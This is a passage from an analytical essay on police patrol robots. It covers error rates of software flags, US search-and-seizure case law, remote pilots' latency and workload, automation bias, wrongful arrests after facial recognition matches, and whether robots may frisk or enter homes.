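Changing the threshold changes both kinds of error. The table uses the same crowd, with invented error rates for each setting.

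| Threshold | Wanted people detected | Others falsely matched | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 2% | 5 | 200 | 2% |
| As in the example | 99% | 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.005% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 83% |

A higher threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct, but the robot misses more wanted people. The best setting depends on what happens after a flag. Police looking for a lost child might accept 200 false flags if a human only had to glance at each picture, but they should accept far fewer if officers were going to stop everyone the robot flagged.

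Good face-matching software now gets a much larger share of its flags right than the 0.5 per cent in the example. With the National Physical Laboratory's figures for the larger watchlist, the same crowd would produce four or five true flags and about two false ones, so roughly 70 per cent would be right. The share was even higher for the Western Australian alerts. Nobody can do this calculation with real numbers for behaviour software, because that would require an error rate and a count of the people who really were behaving suspiciously.

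The total number of flags also matters. Isaacs and colleagues cite Simmons's *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers* (2020), among others, for the prediction that one officer could supervise dozens of robots. At the example's error rates, an officer supervising 24 robots that each passed 10,000 people a day would receive about 1,300 flags a day, 1,200 of them false.

### Whether a flag can justify a stop

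If an American pilot has seen nothing except the robot's flag, the pilot can lawfully order someone to stop only if the flag alone gives reasonable suspicion. The nearest US Supreme Court precedent is a case about a police dog.

In 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired number plate. He walked Aldo, a German shepherd trained to detect drugs, around the truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted again, but Wheetley's search found nothing of interest.

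In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that police do not have to produce records of how often a dog has been wrong in the field to show that its alert gave them probable cause. The Florida Supreme Court had required those records and other evidence in addition to the dog's training and certification. Under the US Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a court can presume that an alert provides probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after controlled tests, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it. The defendant can still argue that the tests were too lax, that the handler cued the dog or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions.

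The Court thought a dog's field records could mislead. Police rarely search a car that the dog ignores, so its misses go unnoticed. A dog that alerts to a car with no drugs in it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. But in a controlled test, the people in charge know where the drugs are.

This reasoning would favour the police if software took the dog's place. An independent laboratory could test and certify a face-matching system, and its matches might then justify a search, or at least a brief stop, which requires less evidence. Judges might not need to understand the software's calculations, since they don't understand how a dog detects drugs either, and the Court was satisfied with evidence that the dog found them.

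But Wheetley used Aldo on one truck, after noticing that its driver was shaking and breathing rapidly, whereas a patrol robot scans everyone. A much smaller share of the robot's alerts will therefore be right, even if it is as reliable as the dog in tests. Reason magazine reported that officers who use a drug dog at a traffic stop often already have grounds for suspicion, but that police in Republic, Washington, still found drugs in only 29 per cent of the vehicles flagged by a dog called Karma.

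Handlers can also influence a dog's alerts. The Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group that supported Harris, cited a University of California study in which handlers expected to find drugs at a site that had none. The dogs gave false alerts 85 per cent of the time. A pilot's expectations can't cue a camera in this way, but the people who choose the watchlist, the training videos and the patrol route influence what the robot flags before the shift begins.

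The Court's preference for controlled tests is also harder to defend for face matching than for dogs. Corsight's software detected 89 per cent of listed people in the laboratory's test but about half in the experiment with actors, so a certificate based on the laboratory's figure might overstate how well it works on patrol. Field records would be more informative than they are for dogs, because officers can establish whether a flagged man is the person on the list. Controlled tests can't fully assess software that flags suspicious conduct, because testers can pay actors to stage a theft but can't settle by experiment which innocent behaviour ought to trigger a flag.

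American law also requires that the grounds for a stop concern the particular person. Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, broadly favours police algorithms. He cites research in which statistical predictions were on average 10 per cent more accurate than human judgement, and he expects better predictions to reduce stops of innocent people. But he concludes that the algorithms in their current form cannot supply reasonable suspicion by themselves, because they often rely on broad generalisations instead of specific conduct. Police would have to combine an algorithm's output with facts about the individual, or developers would have to build such facts into the algorithm.

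This objection is strongest against software that forecasts crime in an area. A robot can flag a particular man for something he has just done, such as pulling at five door handles, and such a flag meets Simmons's requirement. His other conditions are harder to satisfy. He wants judges to understand exactly how an algorithm reaches its result and courts to put numbers on the legal standards, which they have so far avoided doing. Without a number, nobody can say whether a flag with a 9 per cent chance of being right meets the standard.

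In *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, Berman asks whether an algorithm that predicts with 80 per cent accuracy that a car carries drugs would give police probable cause to search it. When people produce that kind of statistical evidence, she writes, courts have consistently found it too general to meet even the most permissive standard. Under that approach, greater accuracy alone would never make the algorithm's prediction sufficient.

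A match to a list is easier to defend. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the US Supreme Court upheld a stop by a deputy who had looked up a truck's plate, learned that its owner had lost his licence and assumed that the owner was driving. The American Constitution Society's *The Originalist Road Not Taken in Kansas v. Glover* explains that the majority treated reasonable suspicion as a much lower standard than proof that something is more likely than not. The deputy's plate check was not in doubt, though, while a face match may identify the wrong person.

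**Deference to officers.** Courts defer to an officer's suspicion partly because they assume the officer is skilled. In *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 case that allowed brief stops on reasonable suspicion, the Supreme Court emphasised that the detective had 30 years' experience of catching thieves in the same neighbourhood. Joh's *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019) argues that this deference loses its basis as machines take over forming suspicion. A pilot who stops someone only because of a flag has contributed no trained observation, so courts ought to give the software's record the weight they gave the detective's experience.

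American courts may not examine that record closely. Sinha (2024), in *The Automated Fourth Amendment*, studied numerous state and federal opinions and found that the law doesn't require scrutiny of the technology's reliability. She proposes that courts assess reliability when deciding whether a search or seizure was reasonable. Fraerman, who examined gunshot detectors, facial recognition and rapid DNA machines, argues that defendants have no meaningful way to raise the issue under the Fourth Amendment. *Florida v. Harris* lets defendants challenge a dog's reliability, but challenging software could require test data and technical details that a private company holds.

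Some police forces already give a facial recognition match less weight than *Harris* gives a certified dog's alert. Detroit's police may use a match only as a lead, never as the sole basis for an arrest. In Western Australia, a live alert alone is not grounds for arrest. The academics Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that in England and Wales an alert alone is not reasonable suspicion, so the person may refuse to answer questions, according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*.

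The legal problem is smaller if the pilot treats the software's flag only as a reason to look. Once the pilot has watched the man try a fifth handle, the suspicion is based on what the pilot saw, and the software's error rate matters much less. American courts treat drug agents' profiles similarly. They consider the facts of the case and give those facts no extra weight for appearing in a profile.

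### What a flag can lead to

In *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Guariglia (2021) describes an unarmed patrol robot whose software decides whether someone looks suspicious and then calls the police. Guariglia argues that even if the robot cannot hurt anyone, calling the police on a person "can prove equally deadly".

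A flag can start a frightening encounter. In 2024 live facial recognition in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, as a suspect. Canmetin and colleagues recount that he then faced an "intimidating" and "aggressive" police stop.

The usual reply is that a human receives the flag and can dismiss it. Greater Manchester Police say that trained officers review alerts before anyone acts on them. A remote pilot could do this with little disturbance to the person flagged, by comparing the face with the photograph and sending the robot back on patrol if they don't match. In the illustrative crowd, the 50 people with false matches might never know about them. This is an advantage over a system that sends armed officers to every alert.

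The reply depends on pilots being willing to dismiss flags, and researchers who watched the London trials saw that officers tended to act on matches, even wrong ones. The reply is also more convincing for flags based on faces than for those based on conduct. A pilot may be able to see that the man on the screen is not the man in the photograph, but he cannot see whether the man has permission to open his sister's car. To find out, the pilot has to keep watching him or speak to him, and an innocent man then has an encounter with the police because of the flag.

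## Can a remote pilot take over in time and judge well?

When software flags a stranger as suspicious, the pilot has to judge that person through a camera, often within a minute or two. How well this works depends on the connection, how many other robots need attention, and whether the pilot checks that the flag is right.

### The handover, step by step

Self-driving vehicles offer a detailed model for handing control to a remote pilot. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) collected experts' accounts of how a remote driver should take over. The vehicle drives itself and sends data while the remote driver waits. When notified, the driver connects, assesses the situation and takes control once the vehicle has reached a safe state. After steering past the problem, the driver brings the vehicle to a safe state again, returns control to the software and monitors it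 until disconnecting.

A police handover would follow much the same order, but unlike a stuck car, which can wait at the kerb, a suspect may walk away, argue or run.

| Step | In the imagined shift | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The flag "vehicle tampering" appears in the control room | The pilot is busy with another robot |
| Opening the feed | The pilot sees the clip and the live video | The link is slow, or the man has left the picture |
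| Working out what has happened | The pilot decides whether he is stealing or looking for a car | The label suggests theft, and the clip omits what came before |
| Taking control | The pilot overrides the robot's own driving | The pilot is unsure which movements the software still controls |
| Acting | The pilot questions the man or orders him to wait | The robot responds late, or the link fails |
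| Handing back | The robot resumes its patrol | The software flags the same man again, because nobody has recorded that he was cleared |

### Delays and lost links

Video takes time to reach the pilot, and commands take time to reach the robot. Seven American self-driving companies answered questions about these delays for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Among those that gave figures, average one-way delays ran from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one company's worst case was 500. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no federal standard limits delays in remote assistance. *Advice, not control* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for its staff abroad.

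A delay of 250 milliseconds each way adds half a second to the pilot's reaction time before the robot responds to an event on the street. That barely affects a conversation, but if the pilot is holding a man with the robot's arm and the man cries out in pain, the gripper keeps squeezing for that half second plus the time the pilot takes to react.

A lost link is a harder problem. Companies often design self-driving cars to pull over and stop if they cannot reach remote staff in time. A patrolling robot could stop too, but a robot that is gripping someone has no equally safe option. If it lets go, a violent suspect may escape or attack someone. If it holds on, it is detaining a person whom no human can release remotely, which comes close to autonomous coercion even though a pilot started it. The designers have to choose between these before the robot goes out, and only letting go avoids detaining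 someone without human control.

### What the pilot cannot see

A pilot sees what the robot's cameras point at. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for automated vehicles, lists the lack of physical sensations and surrounding sounds among operators' difficulties. A pilot could easily miss things an officer on foot might notice, such as the smell of alcohol or a woman across the street waving at the man by the cars.

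Steering by video also takes attention, and operating a weapon takes more. Gilbreath, Ciccimaro and Everett, engineers working for the US Navy, judged in *An Advanced Telereflexive Tactical Response Robot* (2000) that an operator who had to manage driving, steering, camera and weapon at once had a minimal chance of coordinating them in time. They had software avoid obstacles and help point the camera. Current robots do much of this, which leaves the pilot freer to work out what is happening.

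Better displays can also help. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared ways of alerting people who were monitoring autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for rare hazards. Participants reported better awareness with touch cues, alone or combined with visual ones, than with a purely visual display, and they reported no added workload. These findings come from rating questionnaires, which are weaker evidence than a count of the hazards participants caught.

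The software's own description can also mislead. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a question about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash. All seven companies later assured Markey's office that their cars would not follow dangerous advice, although the Waymo car in Austin had done so.

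It is not clear why the agent got it wrong, but Markey's office says a delay may have made the picture out of date. A single yes-or-no answer was enough to send the car past the bus. If a police robot sent its pilot the question "Is this man breaking into cars?", the pilot would be in a similar position. An open question, such as "What is this man doing?", would at least require the pilot to describe the scene.

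### How many robots one pilot can serve

Robotics researchers estimate this with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed as a way to gauge how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. The formula is:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how much of the pilot's time it then needs. If a robot can patrol alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of the pilot's time, the pilot can serve ten other robots while the first one patrols. The fan-out, or number of robots one pilot can handle, is NT/IT + 1, which here is 20/2 + 1 = 11.

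Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) treat this as an upper bound in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. It assumes identical robots that work independently, and it leaves the pilot no spare time. They also point out that a pilot returning to a robot needs time to catch up with its situation. If this takes one minute on top of the two minutes of work, the pilot in the example can serve only seven robots.

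People also check on robots sooner than they need to. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguished how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots a person could handle. If the pilot in the example trusted each robot for only 10 of its 20 minutes, the fan-out would fall from 11 to 6.

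The formula works best for short tasks at predictable intervals, and police encounters are neither short nor predictable. If the pilot of 11 robots spends 15 minutes with the man by the cars, about seven of the other ten will need attention in that time. *Introducing ROADS* discusses the same problem for vehicles and cites earlier researchers who asked how many extra operators a fleet needs when one is busy with a takeover.

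Suppose a pilot's robots together send two flags an hour, at random times, and each leads to a 15-minute encounter. The pilot is then busy half the time and would look idle for the other half on a staffing sheet, but about half of new flags arrive while the pilot is busy. Those flags wait 15 minutes on average, because some of them join a queue. By then the person who was flagged has probably gone. If the robot has blocked the person's path in the meantime, it has held them for a quarter of an hour without any human decision.

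Sharing the work among pilots makes it much more likely that one is free when a flag arrives. If ten pilots share 20 such flags an hour, each is still busy half the time, but only about 4 per cent of flags arrive when all ten are busy. This assumes that flags arrive independently of one another.

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That is enough because the agents only answer questions from the cars' software and do not drive the cars or monitor them continuously. But during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals in one day and sent so many confirmation requests at once that some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). An analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet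 and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which staff may struggle to resolve if they treat each car as a separate case. Police robots would also alert their pilots in bursts, for example when a football match ends or a protest turns violent, which is when pilots most need time to judge well.

### Whether pilots check what the software tells them

A pilot who gets too many flags has a strong reason to approve them quickly. At the error rates in the earlier example, a pilot supervising 24 robots would get a flag about every 66 seconds around the clock, and most would be false.

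Even pilots with plenty of time may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021), a review of automation in policing, notes that people often think algorithms are more neutral than humans, though most users cannot see how the software reaches its results. The paper contrasts the "retail bias" of one official with the "wholesale bias" of software that every official uses. In its example, a prejudiced caseworker affects about 3,000 people a year, while the same prejudice in software used across 30 offices could affect 900,000. Pilots can limit wholesale bias by checking each flag independently instead of approving whatever they receive.

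Zhou, Park and colleagues came close to testing this with police robots in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026). They drove a camera robot around a university campus while 22 actors staged 156 events, such as assaults and thefts from vehicles. They recorded 20 patrols and built software that labels suspicious events, explains each label and gives it a confidence rating of high, medium or low. In the team's own test, about half of the segments the software flagged contained none of the listed events, and it missed about a third of the segments that contained one.

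Nine police professionals from five Virginia agencies then tried the system in sessions of 75 to 120 minutes. One task was to sort real events from false alarms. All nine felt it saved a lot of work compared with watching everything, and six said they could dismiss many false alarms at a glance. This is encouraging for errors that are visible in the picture. Events the software had missed, which a pilot who looks only at flagged clips will also miss, were harder to catch because many were small, brief, poorly lit or near the edge of the frame.

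One detective said they double-checked low-confidence flags carefully but could rely more on high-confidence ones. That is sensible if the ratings are accurate, but the software rates its own flags, so a wrong flag with a high rating would get the least checking.

The researchers did not report how often officers accepted wrong flags. The officers worked from recordings, so nobody had to take over a robot while a suspect walked away. Before the team built the system, another detective said they could pull up four videos at once but not fully make sense of each.

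For *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with eight officers from five Virginia agencies about using robots to look for missing people. They concluded that robots would help only if they needed little supervision. They also cite disaster drills in which rescuers spent disproportionate time working out where a robot was and what it was doing. The two studies share a lead author and recruited from several of the same police agencies, so they support each other less than two independent studies would.

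### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Police investigations are a harder test of how well people check a machine's output. American police are known to have wrongly arrested at least 16 people because of facial recognition matches, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, an ACLU article by Yu and Wessler, describes how the checks failed in cases like these. In at least seven, police put the matched person's photo in a line-up and a witness picked it out. In others, the only check was an officer comparing two pictures. Maryland detectives did this with Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail even though she lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

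Face-matching software looks for similar faces, so an innocent person it picks out will often look like the suspect. A human who compares the same two pictures is repeating the software's test, and a witness at a line-up is doing much the same. Officers also overlooked differences that should have stopped them from making an arrest. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant.

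Many of these cases began with a detective studying old footage, but Jason Killinger's 2023 arrest in Reno, Nevada, was closer to what happens when a patrol robot flags someone. A casino's facial recognition software matched him to a man the casino had banned, security guards stopped him, and a police officer came. Killinger had several identity documents with him, including a driving licence that showed his photo and a different name from the banned man's. The officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and use fingerprints to establish who he was, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

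The officer's explanation for the licence was that Killinger might have conspired with someone at the state's motor vehicle department. He therefore treated evidence that the match was wrong as evidence of a second crime. Killinger's lawyers say the officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened, because the match needed corroboration and had none. Florida police arrested Robert Dillon for a crime committed more than 300 miles from his home. His lawsuit, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, similarly alleges that officers "built a case to confirm" the machine's answer when they should have tested it.

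These cases are only the known failures. Nobody has counted the false matches that officers checked and rejected, so the cases cannot show how often human checking fails. One of them also includes a check that worked. Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used a face match to get a warrant for her arrest. According to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo had reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

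The two forces had the same software output and reached opposite decisions, apparently because one insisted on other evidence. A written rule does not guarantee that officers will do so. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a cheque that someone else had presented, although his lawsuit says police policy there treats face matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Detroit now has a more specific rule that bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law.

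### The case for pilots

A pilot has an advantage over an officer on the street because a suspect can't stab or shoot the pilot through the robot, so the pilot doesn't have to act out of fear for their own life. This leaves open whether distance also makes pilots readier to use force. In *How teleoperated robotics will change patrol response*, English, an acting police captain in Chula Vista, argues that remotely controlled robots would reduce the risk of harm to officers and the public. His main example, a pilot disarming the gunman in a school shooting, is imagined and shows what he hopes robots will do. He also wants pilots to train thoroughly, including in simulations.

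The pilot often has time to check, too. In the imagined shift, the pilot could keep the robot at a distance, replay the clip and check whether one of the parked cars belongs to the man's sister. A supervisor could watch the same video and step in. The robot also records what happened before the flag, and a court could compare that recording with the pilot's account.

The wrongful arrests suggest that these advantages are not enough. Detectives at their desks were in no danger, and many had days or weeks to check a match. The Reno officer did consult a supervisor, who told him to go ahead with the arrest. A pilot who is safe and has time may still not look for evidence that the software is wrong.

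A police department can also use the time it gains to employ fewer pilots. A pilot with several flags waiting may be more rushed than an officer dealing with one suspect. The case for pilots is therefore strongest in a long standoff with one robot and one pilot, and weakest for the routine flags that patrol robots would produce in large numbers.

### What a pilot needs for real control

In debates about autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" refers to more than approving what a machine proposes. For a police pilot, it means being able to reach a different conclusion from the software, and sometimes doing so.

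In the earlier crowd example, a robot sent 5 correct flags and 50 false ones. If the pilot approves them all, officers will stop 50 innocent people. If the pilot approves all the correct flags and rejects nine out of ten false ones, officers will still stop 5 innocent people along with the 5 wanted ones. To limit this to one innocent person, the pilot has to reject 98 per cent of the false flags, which is hard for someone working through a long queue.

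A pilot needs time to judge well, so a pilot handling an encounter should have no other robots to look after. The department therefore needs enough pilots to cover the other robots, including at busy times. If nobody answers a flag, the robot should keep its distance or go back to its route. Otherwise, pilots who were too busy to respond would in effect be approving detentions.

The pilot also needs evidence that doesn't come from the flag. For suspicious behaviour, this means video from before the clip and a camera the pilot can turn. For a face match, it means something other than the face, such as an identity document, and a rule should require the pilot to take the document seriously if it conflicts with the match. It would help if pilots watched the clip and wrote down what they saw before the software showed its label. That takes longer, so a department might reasonably make an exception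 when the software detects a gun.

Dismissing a flag should be as easy as approving it. In their work on missing-person searches, Zhou and colleagues recommend clear dismissal options, adjustable sensitivity and a record that links each suggestion to its evidence. They also cite research in which more detailed displays improved accuracy but slowed people down, so a pilot may need a short reason first and the details on request. Some officers who tried the campus video system asked Zhou and colleagues for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring a case number before a search and auditing searches regularly.

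A department has to measure whether its pilots check the software's flags before approving them. It could mix flags it knows are false into their normal work, using recorded video so that nobody on the street is affected, and count how many they approve. The overall approval rate is not enough, because a pilot who approves 98 per cent of flags could be careless or could be working with excellent software.

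## When may a piloted robot search or detain someone?

In the United States, the justification police need to use a robot depends on which power they are using. They need almost none to film a public street. Searching someone for weapons is harder to justify through a robot than in person, because courts allowed several kinds of weapons search mainly to protect officers from injury. Detention law is easier to apply to robots, but a robot can restrain someone before its pilot has made any decision.

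### When watching becomes a search

Police may use a robot to film in public, but they need a warrant to point some sensors at a home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents in a car across the street from Danny Kyllo's house pointed a heat sensor at it. One wall and part of the roof were unusually warm, which suggested the lamps people use to grow marijuana indoors. The US Supreme Court ruled that this was a search and required a warrant, even though the agents never left the public road. The ruling covers sensors that the public does not generally use and that reveal details of a home the police could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

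The Knightscope K5 and Miami-Dade's patrol car both have thermal cameras. A robot that swept one across every house on its route would do to dozens of homes a night what the agents did to Kyllo's, and police could not get a warrant to scan a whole district. A department would have to keep the sensor pointed at the street or switch it off near homes. The protection may weaken over time. Shops now sell thermal cameras that plug into a phone, so a prosecutor could argue that they are now in general public use.

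In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), officers took a trained drug dog onto Jardines's porch, where it alerted to the smell of marijuana from inside. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, because a porch is legally part of the home and visitors have only limited, implied permission to be there. They may walk up, knock, wait briefly and leave if nobody answers, but they may not bring a drug detector. A robot with a chemical sensor would be in the same position once it turned up someone's front path. On the street the result would probably be different, since the Court has held that a dog sniffing the outside of a lawfully stopped car does not search it. The edge of the pavement is therefore a legal boundary that a department can program into the robot's map.

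Neither case helps someone whom robots film only in public, day after day. The closest precedent is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's phone records without a warrant, and the records placed him near particular phone masts about 101 times a day. The Court ruled that this was a search because people reasonably expect the police not to have a record of all their movements. It relied partly on *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a car, in which five justices had taken the same view even though the car was driven in public.

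The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended *Carpenter* to much shorter periods. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, police used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones in the area. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 phones and eventually three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that looking at only two hours of his movements was not a search. The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three, ruling that the length of the period does not affect whether looking at such records is a search.

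The Supreme Court's ruling on phone location records, *Carpenter v. United States*, has a limited effect on a single patrol robot. The majority distinguished a 1983 case, *United States v. Knotts*, in which police had followed a car on public roads with the help of a radio beeper, because a phone also accompanies its owner into homes and doctors' offices. A robot that follows a man along a street for an hour resembles the beeper more than the phone. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, asked why tracking someone digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer could tail him for as long without conducting one.

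Searching the recordings of a whole fleet is a harder case. Suppose 200 robots store every face and number plate they see for a year, and a detective searches the recordings for everyone who passed a certain clinic on Tuesday afternoon. The U.S. Supreme Court was troubled by much the same power in *Chatrie*, where police could pick a short period from a database that covered everyone all the time. But the robots' recordings would have gaps and would not show what happened inside the clinic.

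Lower courts disagreed about similar systems before *Chatrie*. In 2021, one federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had photographed most of the city from planes by day and kept the pictures for 45 days. Another ruled the same year that police had not searched a man's home when they filmed the outside of it for about 18 months with cameras mounted on poles. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina's NC Criminal Law blog, suggests that *Chatrie* may affect other searches that use a large database to identify a suspect. Its example is internet search terms, so how the decision applies to police video remains open.

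The Policing Project's model rules would require police to get a warrant, except in emergencies, before using a drone to watch private property. The Constitution doesn't generally require one currently, because the Supreme Court decided in 1986 that officers in a plane could look down into a back garden without a warrant. Drones fly lower than planes, often more quietly and at far less cost, so police could use them much more often. For tracking people over time, the project proposes that a state's attorney general or a similar official write the procedures and update them regularly. It reasons that most ground robots are too conspicuous to follow anyone secretly and most drones have short battery lives, but that both limits may disappear.

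Tokson wants courts to oversee AI camera systems too, though under a less demanding standard than an individual warrant. Police could review video after someone reported a crime, but only of places and people obviously connected with it. He also suggests that courts or legislatures might bar the software from generating crime reports itself. Such a rule could have stopped the robot in the imagined shift from flagging the man by the parked cars, and the pilot would never have seen him.

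### Weapons searches with no officer to protect

American police may sometimes search people, cars and houses without a warrant or probable cause to protect themselves from someone nearby who might attack them. Toby Heytens, a federal appeals judge, describes such a search as reasonable if it protects officers from people who "may be armed and presently dangerous", a phrase from *Terry v. Ohio*. Much of that reasoning does not apply when the only officer involved is a pilot several miles away.

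In *Terry*, the Supreme Court allowed a Cleveland detective's frisk of three men. He had watched two of them walk repeatedly past a shop window and peer in, and suspected that they were planning a robbery. After a third man joined them, he patted down the outer clothing of all three and found two guns. The detective was within arm's reach of men who might shoot him, whereas a pilot who suspects that someone has a gun can reverse the robot, keep talking and warn other officers. Isaacs and colleagues take up Simmons's point that a rule meant to protect officers gives little reason to let a remotely operated robot frisk people.

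*Michigan v. Long* (1983) extended the frisk to cars. Two deputies found David Long's car in a ditch at night. He seemed to be under the influence of something, and they saw a large hunting knife on the floor of the car. They patted him down, then searched the inside of the car for other weapons and found marijuana. The Court approved the search, partly because a driver whom police release will get back into the car and could reach a hidden gun while the officers are still nearby. If the driver is dealing only with a robot, the gun would endanger passengers and passers-by but no officers.

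In *Maryland v. Buie* (1990), police arrested Jerome Buie at home for an armed robbery as he came up from the basement. A detective went down to check for anyone else and found a red tracksuit like the one a robber had worn. The Court allowed this kind of quick search, called a protective sweep. Officers making an arrest in a home may check the spaces right next to the place of arrest without any suspicion. To look further, they need specific facts suggesting that a dangerous person is hiding there. The sweep protects officers from an ambush, but if a robot is alone in the hallway, an ambush there could damage only equipment.

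Tokson proposes revising the rules for all three kinds of search when police use robots, partly because robots reduce the danger to officers. He also argues that limiting where robots can search would limit overenforcement and abuse, so his proposal depends only partly on how safe the pilot is. He worries that constant surveillance could give police probable cause to arrest almost anyone for something minor, such as jaywalking, and that the arrest would then allow a search.

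Police would keep that power if courts narrowed only the officer-safety searches. They may search a person they have lawfully arrested both to find weapons and to stop the person destroying evidence, and the second reason applies equally when a robot is present. A pilot who could not frisk a man on suspicion might therefore look for a minor offence to arrest him for. Tokson's proposal would work better with a limit on the offences for which a pilot may arrest someone. He makes a similar suggestion, that civilian boards decide which crimes AI systems may police.

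Reid argues instead that the Fourth Amendment should apply to robots exactly as it does to human officers. But she focuses on efficiency and leaves officer safety aside, so she doesn't explain why a machine should have a power that exists to keep people from being shot. Isaacs and colleagues more usefully distinguish rules that restrict police from rules that give them extra powers. An arbitrary search does the same harm whether a person or a robot carries it out, so the restrictions should generally apply to robots too. The extra powers need a new justification, especially those that exist because policing is dangerous.

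#### Bystanders and officers on the way

One reply is that a hidden weapon can endanger people other than the police. In *Terry*, the Court referred to protecting the officer and others nearby. If a caller reports a man threatening people with a gun outside a school, the danger to those people could justify a frisk even if the pilot is safe. But this reasoning applies only when people are nearby and there are specific reasons to think the man might attack them. It would not justify a frisk on an empty street at 1:40 in the morning. Even in a crowd, the pilot might protect people better by moving them back than by bringing a mechanical arm close to a man with a gun.

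Officers also often arrive after the robot, to make an arrest or continue the investigation, and a man with a concealed gun could shoot them. But they can frisk him when they arrive if they reasonably suspect that he is armed and dangerous, so the robot would rarely need to frisk him first. A pilot who could have finished the encounter alone might send for an officer just so that the officer could frisk him. Courts could prevent this by asking whether the police needed an officer there for some other reason.

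The argument about later arrivals is strongest for house sweeps, because an arrest in a home usually ends with officers taking the person away. If officers have to go in, sending a robot through the other rooms first protects them and makes it less likely that someone hiding there will startle an armed officer. In many cases, the pilot could instead tell the suspect to come outside. Then no officers would be in the house to be ambushed, which would remove their main reason for a sweep.

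Other people in the house may also need protection, so Isaacs and colleagues suggest allowing a robot sweep only if officers have reason to believe that others are present. This is narrower than *Buie* in one respect, because it would end the automatic check of adjoining spaces. But someone's presence doesn't show that they are dangerous or in danger, and it isn't by itself a reason to search their bedroom. Police can already enter a home without a warrant to help someone who is seriously hurt or about to be. A better rule for robots might require facts suggesting either that kind of emergency or a threat to officers who have to go inside themselves.

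The Policing Project would ban police from using a robot to touch someone in order to find weapons or contraband, except when necessary to prevent an imminent risk of death or injury. The exception would cover the man outside the school. However, the ban applies only to physical contact, and Isaacs and colleagues report that some scholars expect police robots to carry scanners that see through clothing. A scan is less unpleasant than a mechanical pat-down, but it can reveal much more than a weapon. The project's separate warrant rule might cover scans if a court decided that a human officer with the same scanner would need a warrant.

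### Robots inside homes

Under the Policing Project's warrant rule, police would need a warrant to send a robot into private property whenever a human officer would need one to enter. The same would apply to surveillance from outside, such as pointing a heat sensor at a house. The usual exceptions, including emergencies, would remain. The rule's wording follows a 2023 Massachusetts bill.

This rule rules out the argument that nobody has entered a home if only a machine went through the door. Courts would probably reject that argument anyway, since the agents in *Kyllo* conducted a search without entering the home. It is still useful because an officer deciding whether to send a robot into a hallway at night would not have to predict what a court would decide.

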